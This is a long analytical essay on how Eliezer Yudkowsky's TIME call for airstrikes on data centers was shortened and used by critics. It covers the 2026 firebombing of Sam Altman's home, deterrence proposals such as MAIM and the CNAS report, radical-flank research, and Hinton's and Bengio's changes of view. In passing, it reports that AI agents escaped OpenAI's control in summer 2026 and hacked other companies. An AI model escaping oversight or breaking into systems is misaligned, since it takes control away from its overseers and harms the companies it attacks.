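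Andreessen answered the argument about extinction, then used the airstrikes to justify discussing the people making it. He also changed their premise by presenting the reasoning as precautionary, as if they held that governments must be ready to kill to prevent a catastrophe because nobody can rule one out. Yudkowsky had made a much stronger claim, that everyone's death was the most likely result of building a superhuman AI with anything like present methods. Weakening that premise distorts the proposal more than leaving out the treaty does. Bombing a building over a danger that merely can't be ruled out would be mad, but if the danger is close to certain, the critic has to explain whether the forecast or the remedy is wrong.

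LeCun, a machine learning researcher, made Yudkowsky himself a symbol. He spoke of "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" while explaining to TIME why he did not expect AI to threaten humanity, a question unrelated to the merits of airstrikes. Vivek Haldar, a computer scientist, praised biologists for regulating themselves without "advocating for airstriking labs". He also changed the target from data centers, which Yudkowsky had written about, to the laboratories where researchers work.

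California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, gave opponents of regulation an obvious occasion to bring up Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Among machine learning researchers, Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Ng argued that it should have regulated harmful uses rather than a general technology. Li thought it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and so hurt open-source work and universities. Both objections address the bill itself, and their merit doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky wrote. An opponent who responded to the bill by bringing up airstrikes would have been changing the subject to what some of its supporters might want next.

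In 2026, a reader of Human Progress, a newsletter that takes an optimistic view of technology, commented that Yudkowsky's proposal "should have been treated as a career-ending argument". The commenter first described the proposal fairly fully, saying that nations should be willing to bomb data centers and accept a heightened risk of nuclear conflict. By the end of the comment, the commenter had shortened this to "bombing datacenters". In a reply to another reader, who had meanwhile said that bombing *databases* should always be an option, the commenter wrote "We should bomb datacenters to prevent it" in quotation marks, as though somebody had said so.

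The first reader did argue that people who make extraordinary claims must prove them, and that thought experiments had not done so. The reader used the bombing to show what was at stake if the proof was bad. That is a legitimate use of it, though the reader didn't mention that the strikes would enforce an international ban.

| Version | Governments would strike | A ban would be in place | Only rogue sites |
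|---|---|---|---|
| DatacenterDynamics, headline | Not stated | Mentions a ban | Yes |
| AI Magazine, headline | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Futurism, headline | Not stated | No | No |
| Riccio, opening sentence | Not stated | No | No |
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Yes | Lists a ban separately | No |
| Reader of Human Progress, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

In these examples, the first coverage had already dropped the conditions. Later critics restored one of them, as Andreessen and the *Human Progress* reader both made clear that armed forces or nations would do the bombing. None of the six versions comes from a machine learning researcher, despite Futurism's label for Yudkowsky.

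### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The question of who was supposed to do the bombing became much more important on 10 April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. FBI special agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, gave the time as about 3:37 a.m. and identified the attacker as Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had traveled from Texas. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m., according to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document in three parts. There were no reports of injuries.

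The first part, "Your Last Warning", listed the names and addresses of people who apparently ran or invested in AI companies. Moreno-Gama wrote in it that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

Prosecutors and the defense disagree about Moreno-Gama's motive. In the US Department of Justice's press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), US attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The release also states that he is presumed innocent. He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to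 AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI and had acted during a mental health crisis. In July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

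Both accounts could be partly right. Someone losing touch with reality may still build his delusions from what he has been reading.

The evidence about his reading is weaker than much of the commentary suggested. Villalobos mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the TIME article in the complaint, but it was only meant to justify the charges and an arrest, and Villalobos says it does not include every known fact about the investigation. The full document might settle the matter, but San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, refused to release it because she thought that would spread his message, according to IBTimes UK's *The AI 'Last Warning' Manifesto*. A Substack account in his name had discussed extinction by AI. Asked about it at a news conference on 13 April, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco said investigators still had work to do on that material (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

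Less reliable sources make stronger claims. Attack of the Fanboy, a site mostly about video games, reported that Moreno-Gama's posts cited warnings from Elon Musk and Yudkowsky. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a polemic against the movement from Garry's List, claimed that four months before the attack Moreno-Gama had recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025. If these reports are right, he knew Yudkowsky's forecast, but they do not show that he had read the TIME article or had airstrikes in mind.

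Moreno-Gama's alleged actions also resemble neither the article nor the caricature of it. Someone acting on "bomb the data centers" would presumably look for a data center, but he allegedly went to an executive's house and an office building. He also knew of another precedent. In an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to the television station KRDO. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of an American health insurer.

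### How critics used the attack

Moreno-Gama's connection with the campaign group PauseAI gave critics their most concrete evidence. PauseAI said he had no role in the group. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous" enough for someone to flag it. Garry's List claimed that he held "six community roles within PauseAI" and was not a lone wolf. On Discord a "role" is often just a tag on a user's account, which may explain the contradiction. Attack of the Fanboy reports that when he wrote in December that it was time to act, a moderator immediately warned him that advocating violence would get him banned.

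Shapira recalled a few days later that Andreessen had reacted to the Discord connection on social media with words to the effect of "checks out". Someone who responds this way assumes, without argument, that concern about AI risk leads to firebombs, and treats one firebomb as confirmation.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a commentator on the movement who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argued in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". Garry's List similarly described the attack as the predictable endpoint of an ideology.

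This charge is about the forecast, and it would be just as strong if Yudkowsky had never mentioned airstrikes. It is also hard to limit the charge to him, since Hinton and Bengio have warned of extinction and Altman himself signed the extinction statement. *It's going to get ugly on the AI front*, a post on Freethought Blogs, quotes a writer who called Moreno-Gama a reader of Yudkowsky but blamed AI executives. The writer said the executives had spent a decade telling people that their product might end humanity, and that they should "own this outcome". The blogger agreed, although he thought anyone who cited Yudkowsky was deranged.

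The same post warns against attributing all the violence to fear of extinction. Earlier that week, someone fired 13 shots into the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a new data center, and left a sign reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Police also arrested two people for allegedly shooting at Altman's house less than two days after the firebombing. According to the quoted writer, little was known about the motives in either case. Many people dislike data centers because of electricity bills, water use and noise, and some may never have heard of alignment.

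Altman responded on his blog by calling for calmer rhetoric and posting a photograph of his husband and their baby, which he hoped might dissuade the next attacker, according to Dawn's *US prosecutors say OpenAI firebomber was trying to kill boss Sam Altman*. Yudkowsky argued in his 2026 essay that only law, not private violence, could prevent extinction.

### The debate between Alioto and Shapira

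The AI engineer John Alioto made the clearest attempt to connect the article itself with the attack. He has built AI systems for 25 years, for companies including Microsoft and Google, so he is closer to being a machine learning researcher than most of the people who publicly made the charge. He accepted an invitation Shapira had posted on social media for somebody to come on his podcast and argue that people worried about extinction had in any way called for violence.

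Shapira introduced his guest, Alioto, as holding that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that "helped create this moment". Alioto himself was more careful, saying that it made no sense to hold Shapira culpable for other people's crimes and that the discussion was "not about blame". The two statements are compatible, since an author can contribute to a violent atmosphere without being guilty of what a stranger does in it. But the claim that Yudkowsky's words contributed is very hard to test, because no one can observe the same three years without the article.

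Shapira argued that he and the movement's leaders do act as though extinction were an urgent danger, and that they do not call for lawless violence. He granted that they accept violence as a last resort against someone who flagrantly breaks an established policy, but said that so does everyone who proposes a law, and that there is no violence if the would-be violators comply. His defense is convincing for taxes and for arms treaties among their members, but less so for countries that never signed, which was Alioto's objection.

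They also discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of "airstrikes". Critics would have found that phrase much harder to turn into a slogan, but it is the kind of euphemism he says he learned from Orwell to avoid. It would also have been less clear on the point that caused the worst misunderstanding. Readers who thought an airstrike meant a nuclear attack would hardly have found "strong deterrent" more reassuring, because people ordinarily use "deterrent" to refer to nuclear weapons.

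Shapira said that all people remember of the article is "the airstrikes on data centers quote". His remark is good evidence that the line has lasted, because he admires the article and would rather people remembered its argument. But it is one man's impression, and he probably hears the line more often than most people because he spends his working life arguing with critics.

### What is fair about the short version

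Yudkowsky has said that he worded the sentence carefully, and since he was writing for a mass-market magazine, he could have expected people to repeat the most startling thing in the article. Every position gets shorter as it circulates. Nobody considers it a smear to call the pause letter "the six-month pause," although the name omits that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

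The caricature is partly true. Yudkowsky did want governments to bomb data centers under certain circumstances, and as of 2026 he has not withdrawn the idea. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They want nations to be prepared to bomb unregistered data centers even at the risk of nuclear war.

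In one respect, the short version makes Yudkowsky's proposal sound milder than it is, because it leaves out that the target could be in a country that never agreed to the ban. Under the full text, a coalition could bomb a data center in a poor country that hadn't signed and was training a model for medical research, because Yudkowsky was willing to drop his exemption for biology if it caused complications. Someone who learns this may well like the proposal less.

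Whether the omissions are unfair depends on what they lead a listener to believe. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will object to bombing any data center over it, even with the treaty and the word "rogue" restored. But "bomb the data centers" omits who would do the bombing. In 2023 most people probably assumed that only an air force could do it. After a firebombing, the phrase can sound like advice to individuals, a reading the article rules out. A critic who uses the line then ought to say that Yudkowsky was addressing governments.

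### Whether critics needed it

Critics had other ways to ridicule Yudkowsky before and after the article. Bloomberg had already used the label "AI Doomer", and LeCun had mocked the paper clip scenario. VICE's story mentioned the airstrikes but also brought in *The Terminator* and Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who did not help create it. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the basilisk on his forum, and VICE used the ban to make him look unhinged. After the attack in 2026, Weiss-Blatt and Garry's List pointed to his book, whose title was already a slogan.

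So critics would very likely have found another emblem, but perhaps not one they could use in the same way. Paper clips and the basilisk make a belief look silly, while the airstrikes let a critic call the believers dangerous, as Andreessen did. That accusation can also be made against people whose beliefs are quite moderate. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent can easily disown the basilisk, but disowning the airstrikes requires explaining why a 5 percent chance of everyone dying doesn't justify extreme measures. There is a good explanation, but it takes longer to give than the accusation does.

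Most of the people known to have used the airstrike line already opposed concern about AI risk, or at least give no sign that the line converted them. Andreessen had independent reasons for rejecting the danger, and LeCun had dismissed it since 2016. The *Human Progress* reader complained that the proposal should have ended Yudkowsky's career but that respectable people had largely absorbed it, which would be an odd complaint if the caricature had worked.

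The line may have mattered more to people who had not yet formed an opinion. Someone who started a doctorate in machine learning in 2024 could have first heard of Yudkowsky as the man who wanted to bomb data centers, and felt no need to look up his reasons. That person would not remember being put off, because they had no earlier view to compare with. Finding out how common this is would require asking younger researchers where they first heard the idea that AI might kill everyone, and what they had heard about the people who believed it.

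## The view that it widened what could be openly discussed

On this view, Yudkowsky made it easier for others to call for slower AI development, even if they disliked his article.

One way the article could have widened discussion is by making other proposals seem moderate by contrast. Someone who has just read a demand to shut down every large GPU cluster, and to bomb any that a rogue country builds, may find a six-month pause rather mild. When a movement's radicals change how much support its moderates get, researchers who study protest call this a radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative, if people hold the radicals against the whole movement.

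The article could also widen discussion by example. Once a mainstream magazine had printed the claim that AI would kill everyone, other people could repeat it with less fear of looking foolish. This is usually called widening the Overton window, the range of positions people can state in public without being dismissed out of hand.

The contrast between the two demands affects only people who know both and can tell them apart. To have had an effect as an example, the article need only have led someone to say something they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Either effect could have occurred alongside harm elsewhere, since the article could have made extinction easier to bring up in Washington while embarrassing worried researchers in front of their colleagues.

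### The question at the White House

Extinction came up in Washington within a day, when Peter Doocy asked about AI at the daily White House press briefing on the afternoon of 30 March 2023. The transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), lists him only as "Peter", but Asher (2023) identifies him as Doocy of Fox News in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*.

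Doocy began with the pause letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

Doocy then turned to the TIME article. He said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree "that does not sound good". She and others in the room laughed, and she told him that his delivery was quite something. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She referred again to the comprehensive process and added, "We have seen the letter." He asked whether President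 Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, which has no bearing on Yudkowsky's argument. She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and soon thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter returned to the subject of an American journalist whom Russia had detained, and apologized for raising "a little more serious topic".

Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes, TIME or Yudkowsky's name, although Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified him afterwards. So the briefing can't have made it easier to discuss bombing data centers. But Doocy did quote the article's forecast of extinction, which probably wouldn't have come up that day otherwise. He had started with the letter, and would presumably have asked about that even without the article.

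The laughter is harder to interpret. If a position is inside the Overton window only when people do not dismiss it out of hand, this one was still outside. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts make light of a comet that is about to destroy the Earth. But although the press secretary laughed at the question, she still had to answer it, and she did not say that the fear was baseless.

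### Experiments on radical flanks

The best evidence for the contrast comes from *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group, which stayed the same throughout, and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied the other group's demands separately from its tactics.

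Participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more when the other group used tactics such as violence or destroying property. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

That makes the TIME article a poor fit. Its demand was extreme, but writing for a magazine is a very conventional way to campaign. The violence was part of the demand, because Yudkowsky wanted governments to use it to enforce a ban they had already agreed on, not to pressure them into agreeing. The closest equivalent in the experiments is a group that campaigns peacefully for something shocking, and such a group did not help the moderates.

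Many readers did not make this distinction. Those who thought Yudkowsky was encouraging private attacks may have put him in the same category as people who smash laboratories, and the pause letter could have benefited from the contrast. If so, it benefited from a misreading that he spent the next two days trying to correct.

Other experiments are less encouraging for moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants a fake newspaper article about a protest and varied whether the movement had a radical wing. In their first study, of 485 people, radicals raised support for the moderates in a British campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. In the second, of 455 people, which used an American movement against fracking, the only effect was lower support for the radicals themselves. Participants who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly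 to the choice of tactics. If that holds for AI, the TIME article would have had little effect on a researcher like LeCun and the most effect on those who already half agreed with Yudkowsky, who were also the people his allies most feared losing.

In an earlier paper with Chloe Kovacheff, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Willer and Feinberg reported three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. This is compatible with the 2022 result, since someone can think worse of animal rights in general and better of the most moderate group that defends them. But the earlier paper counts "inflammatory rhetoric" as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. If the airstrike sentence was a tactic at all, it was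 inflammatory rhetoric, and the experiments imply that it would reduce support for the cause as a whole.

All of these participants were members of the public judging a dispute that wasn't theirs. Machine learning researchers who read the pause letter were judging claims about their own field, and in many cases their own jobs. Yudkowsky could make a six-month pause seem short to them, but he could hardly convince someone who trained similar models and thought GPT-4 harmless that it was dangerous. Aaronson, one of the few researchers who discussed both texts in detail, found Yudkowsky's position coherent and used it to show how vague the letter's more moderate signatories had been.

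The experimenters also made sure that participants knew which group was which. Outside the laboratory, when the press secretary was asked about the article, she said that she had seen the letter. People who confuse the article with the letter cannot see the letter as mild by comparison.

None of this rules out a contrast effect among researchers, and AI Impacts can't settle the matter because it has no figures on support for a slowdown from before the article. But anyone who claims the effect is extrapolating from a different kind of radicalism and a different kind of audience.

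### Strikes without a worldwide halt

It is easier to investigate whether the article, by its example, made it acceptable to say such things openly, because one can read what people have published since. The airstrikes are a good place to start, because they were the part of the article that shocked people most.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which discusses attacks on data centers at length. Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher and directs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

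They called their main idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A country that alone possessed superintelligence could threaten the security and even the survival of its rivals.
2. Its rivals would therefore try to stop it before it got there.
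3. They could do so fairly easily, because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to "kinetic strikes", which means physical attacks, on data centers.
4. Knowing this, each country has a reason not to make a bid for dominance in the first place.

"Superintelligence Strategy" offered MAIM partly as a description, since it claimed that MAIM already captured the position of the leading AI powers. That makes it more acceptable to say than Yudkowsky's proposal, because an analyst can predict that governments will bomb data centers without asking them to, and can also regret the prospect.

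People who study AI policy analyzed the idea much as they would any other. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) reduces it to three claims and two conclusions and examines the grounds for each. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a LessWrong post, uses a quantitative model to estimate how far destroying chips would set back the two countries. It estimates a delay of roughly one to five years even after extensive attacks, and a government could recover much of the lost time by nationalizing the surviving chips.

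That estimate is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who thought it might take thirty years to learn how to make a superhuman AI safe. Bombing alone could not delay development that long, so he needs the rest of his plan, especially the control of chip sales, to keep the target from rebuilding.

By December 2025, military action to stop AI development had become a familiar proposal. The Dispatch (2025) published an article about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It described a debate that ranged from a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI to "military preemption" to stop anyone from building it. The article called for more humility and nuance than either position allowed, but it treated preemption as a policy that people held and expressed no outrage at it.

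The bluntest discussion so far is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to the government. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is near or already here, and asks how it would affect US-China rivalry. He doubts that the first country to build it would automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost.

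One of Stokes's nine recommendations is to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington would step in to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while attacks with missiles and bombs would be the final and "most dangerous" option. Like Futurism's headline about Yudkowsky, TechRadar's presented a last resort as plain advice.

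At an online event about a week after the report came out, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Yudkowsky had barely addressed this question.

Online commenters mocked Stokes's report, one of them by warning of a "magic bean gap", and TechRadar put a joke in its headline. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said that striking data centers over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likened such talk to terrorism, called it "startling" that it could circulate so openly in Washington, and complained that the main American news media had largely ignored the report. Global Times had obvious reasons to be outraged.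 Still, unlike in 2023, a version of the proposal to bomb data centers now came from an established Washington think tank, even if technology sites continued to treat it as outlandish.

No prominent machine learning researcher seems to have reacted publicly to Stokes's report. They had said little about the airstrikes in 2023 either.

### Whether the strategists owe anything to Yudkowsky

The strategists' proposals contradict Yudkowsky's article on a basic point, which is a reason to doubt that they followed his lead. He had told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", because he thought everyone would die no matter who built a superhuman AI. Stokes's scenario is about who gets AGI first. If Yudkowsky is right, an American strike on a Chinese data center would save nobody as long as American companies continued their own training runs.

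"Superintelligence Strategy" is somewhat closer to the article. MAIM is meant to restrain any country that bids for dominance, including the United States, so if it worked perfectly it might keep every country from building superintelligence. But it relies on each country's fear of its rivals, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also urge countries to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI in the meantime.

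| Proposal | Who would attack | What the attack should prevent | Would the attackers halt their own large training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME article, 2023 | Countries that had agreed on a worldwide halt | Extinction by anyone's AI | Yes |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", 2025 | Any country that feared a rival's bid for dominance | One country's dominance through AI | Not in general |
| Stokes, 2026 | The United States | China reaching AGI first | No |

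The strategists also had closer sources for their idea. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present it as a successor to nuclear strategy, which has considered preventive attacks since the 1940s. American officials had also been treating AI as a race with China for some time, and people who think their country must not lose a race will eventually consider hindering their rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the race framing partly to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, and names Schmidt among those who influenced the Biden administration. By January 2025, Axios reporters were saying that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China.

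In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. After that, people could regard a data center as a military target without any theory about superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* discusses how to defend data centers. It notes that companies already train models on clusters of over 100,000 GPUs and that a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Such a site is very hard to hide, and an air force would have noticed it even if TIME had never published Yudkowsky's article.

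Futurism connected Stokes with Yudkowsky when its story on the report reminded readers that Stokes was not the first to suggest bombing as a way to stop powerful AI. This shows that journalists remember the TIME article, but not that it influenced Stokes. A missing acknowledgment would not rule out influence either, because an ambitious policy analyst might prefer not to cite a man whom many researchers consider a crank, even if he got the idea from him.

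Hendrycks is the most interesting case because he is a machine learning researcher who had worried about extinction for years. He may have found it easier to write about strikes in 2025 because someone else had already faced the abuse for proposing them. Or he may have chosen the language of deterrence to distance himself from the article. The text of "Superintelligence Strategy" does little to show which explanation is right.

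### A halt without strikes

While the strategists took up the bombing and left out the worldwide halt, others did the reverse.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they repeat the article's main argument at book length and again accept the bombing of data centers. The book is not evidence that the article emboldened other people, because Yudkowsky was already outspoken. Its reception is better evidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that it was an instant bestseller and that its admirers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a member of the House of Representatives, held up a copy in Congress.

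They were promoting the book, so they naturally mentioned the people who liked it, and someone can praise the book without agreeing with its proposals about bombing. Still, there has been a clear change since 2023. Reporters and a press secretary laughed then at "literally everyone on Earth will die", but less than three years later a congressman was showing his colleagues a book with almost the same claim as its title.

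Sherman did this before the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and hacked other companies, so that episode cannot explain his interest. The article may have helped indirectly by making its author famous enough for a large publisher to want his book. But nearly three years of rapid progress in AI could have made Congress receptive even without the article.

Other politicians have called for some kind of halt and cited other people. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a moratorium on building new AI data centers "until strong national safeguards are in place", according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026). He said what people once saw as science fiction could soon become real, and a superintelligent AI could threaten the human race. Later that year, he supported a similar warning by citing Geoffrey Hinton, who has put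 the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

Representative Yassamin Ansari went further than Sanders, calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Her call comes close to the title of Yudkowsky's article. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that she was responding to a post by Alexandr Wang, one of the three men who proposed MAIM and by then Meta's chief AI officer. Wang had warned that people might lose control of a self-improving AI, and wrote that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn the public before Congress acted.

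She, like Sanders, takes the warning seriously because of who gives it. Neither seems to need Yudkowsky as an authority. If the article helped them, it did so indirectly, by making Hinton or people inside the companies more willing to speak, but Hinton also had his own reasons for speaking.

Calling for a halt without airstrikes also has a drawback. Reason objected that an American moratorium would give the country's rivals a dangerous advantage, as critics had said of the pause letter in 2023. Yudkowsky's answer to this objection relies on force, so anyone who wants a halt without force needs a different one.

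In July 2026, employees of the AI companies called on the US government, in an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", to build the capacity to "pace", or slow down, the automation of AI research through international coordination. More than 1,300 people signed, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute finds three claims in the letter: that the leading companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that the option to slow it down is a good way to deal with them. In its report on those claims, the institute recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

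The letter asks for an option to slow down, which is a much smaller request than a shutdown, and it does not ask for military force. But it supports Yudkowsky's claim in TIME that many researchers were privately worried and caught in a collective action problem, because more than a thousand employees signed it in 2026 to ask governments to solve this kind of problem. Not all of the signatories are machine learning researchers, and people who want a way to slow AI research do not necessarily expect AI to kill everyone. Still, they were openly criticizing the pace of their own industry while working in it, which few employees had done in the spring of 2023.

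The letter's own claims suggest that the signatories were responding to how much of their work AI was already doing, a more immediate cause than an article from three years earlier. The misbehavior of AI agents that summer may also have led some people to sign, though it is not among the letter's three claims. Somebody would have to ask the signatories when they first felt able to say such things at work to find out whether the article played any part. Some would have been students in 2023 and might well name Yudkowsky as an influence, while others might say they signed because he had nothing to do with the letter.

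## The view that other events of 2023 mattered more

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement eleven weeks later. The pause letter, the TIME article and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google came in between. A researcher who grew more alarmed that spring, or angrier at people who were alarmed, could have been reacting to any of these events, and Yudkowsky's article is not the most obvious cause. He was an outsider writing in a news magazine, whereas colleagues had signed the letter and anyone in the field could try GPT-4 themselves.

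So far, this argument is plausible but untested. One can test it by checking whether opinions had started to shift before the article, what reasons people gave for changing their minds, and whether researchers raised objections that only the article could have provoked.

### Movement before and after 29 March

On the day the article appeared, a LessWrong user who posted extracts from it reported "a significant change in the Overton window" over the past few weeks. The user admired the article and hoped it would pave the way for a moratorium, so they had no motive to credit earlier events. But this is one person's impression, posted on a site that Yudkowsky founded, and it may not describe conversations among machine learning researchers.

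Hinton's statements are better evidence. CBS published an interview with him on 25 March, four days before the TIME article, and the LessWrong post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes the relevant part. Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. He would not completely rule out five years, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way". When the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed, put the chance somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and then called it "not inconceivable".

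Yoshua Bengio had also changed his position before TIME published Yudkowsky's article. The Future of Life Institute had consulted him on the pause letter, which came out hours before the article, so the article can't explain why he supported the letter.

The dates after 29 March support this view less. In the CBS interview Hinton seemed more worried about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons than about an AI that nobody could control. Six weeks later he was telling reporters that there was a significant chance of AI wiping out humanity. Bengio's shift was at least as large. In early April he still thought the main danger was people misusing AI, and by August he was writing about losing control of it. Both men took their most alarming public positions after the article, so the dates alone cannot rule out its influence.

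### What Hinton and Bengio said had changed their minds

Hinton met a reporter from The Spectator ten minutes after the New York Times announced that he was leaving Google. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he says he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building. He now suspected that digital intelligence was better, mainly because of how it shares knowledge. People can teach each other only slowly, but if thousands of copies of the same digital system each learn something different, every copy can immediately have what all the others learned.

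He described the change in similar terms elsewhere. Fortune (2023) quotes him as having "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and according to the New Statesman, he dated the change to "a few months ago". The CBS interview fits this account because it shows that his expectations had already shifted by March.

Hinton gave The Spectator three reasons for leaving Google. At 75 he found technical work harder, he thought his praise of the company would be more credible from outside, and he knew he censored himself while he worked there. The self-censorship may explain why he sounded so much more alarmed in May than in March. He could have held the stronger opinion all along and waited until he was free to express it.

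He mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor the article in that interview, even when he discussed stopping. He saw no chance "whatsoever" of a pause because China would carry on if the West stopped, which is the standard objection to the pause letter. If he had been thinking of the TIME article, he would have had to add that Yudkowsky proposed using force against holdouts.

Bengio gave a much fuller account in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. Then GPT-4 showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to bring into neural networks, and it had probably done so without any fundamental change in design. He had been working for over two years on a method that might close the rest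 of the gap. He concluded that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away, though he had previously expected it to take decades or centuries.

Bengio also argues that an AI with only the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people, because digital hardware has advantages over brains. Computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than human speech, which carries about 39 bits of information per second. He thinks Hinton explained this point nicely in a talk at Cambridge in May. Bengio does not say that the talk changed his mind, but he names Hinton in explaining his concern and never names Yudkowsky.

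Bengio's history also suggests that arguments alone did not easily change his mind. He had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He writes that he understood its case about misaligned AI intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course, because the danger seemed so distant. Since a whole book by a respected colleague had not persuaded him, it would be surprising if a short magazine article by Yudkowsky had, unless ChatGPT had already mostly changed his mind.

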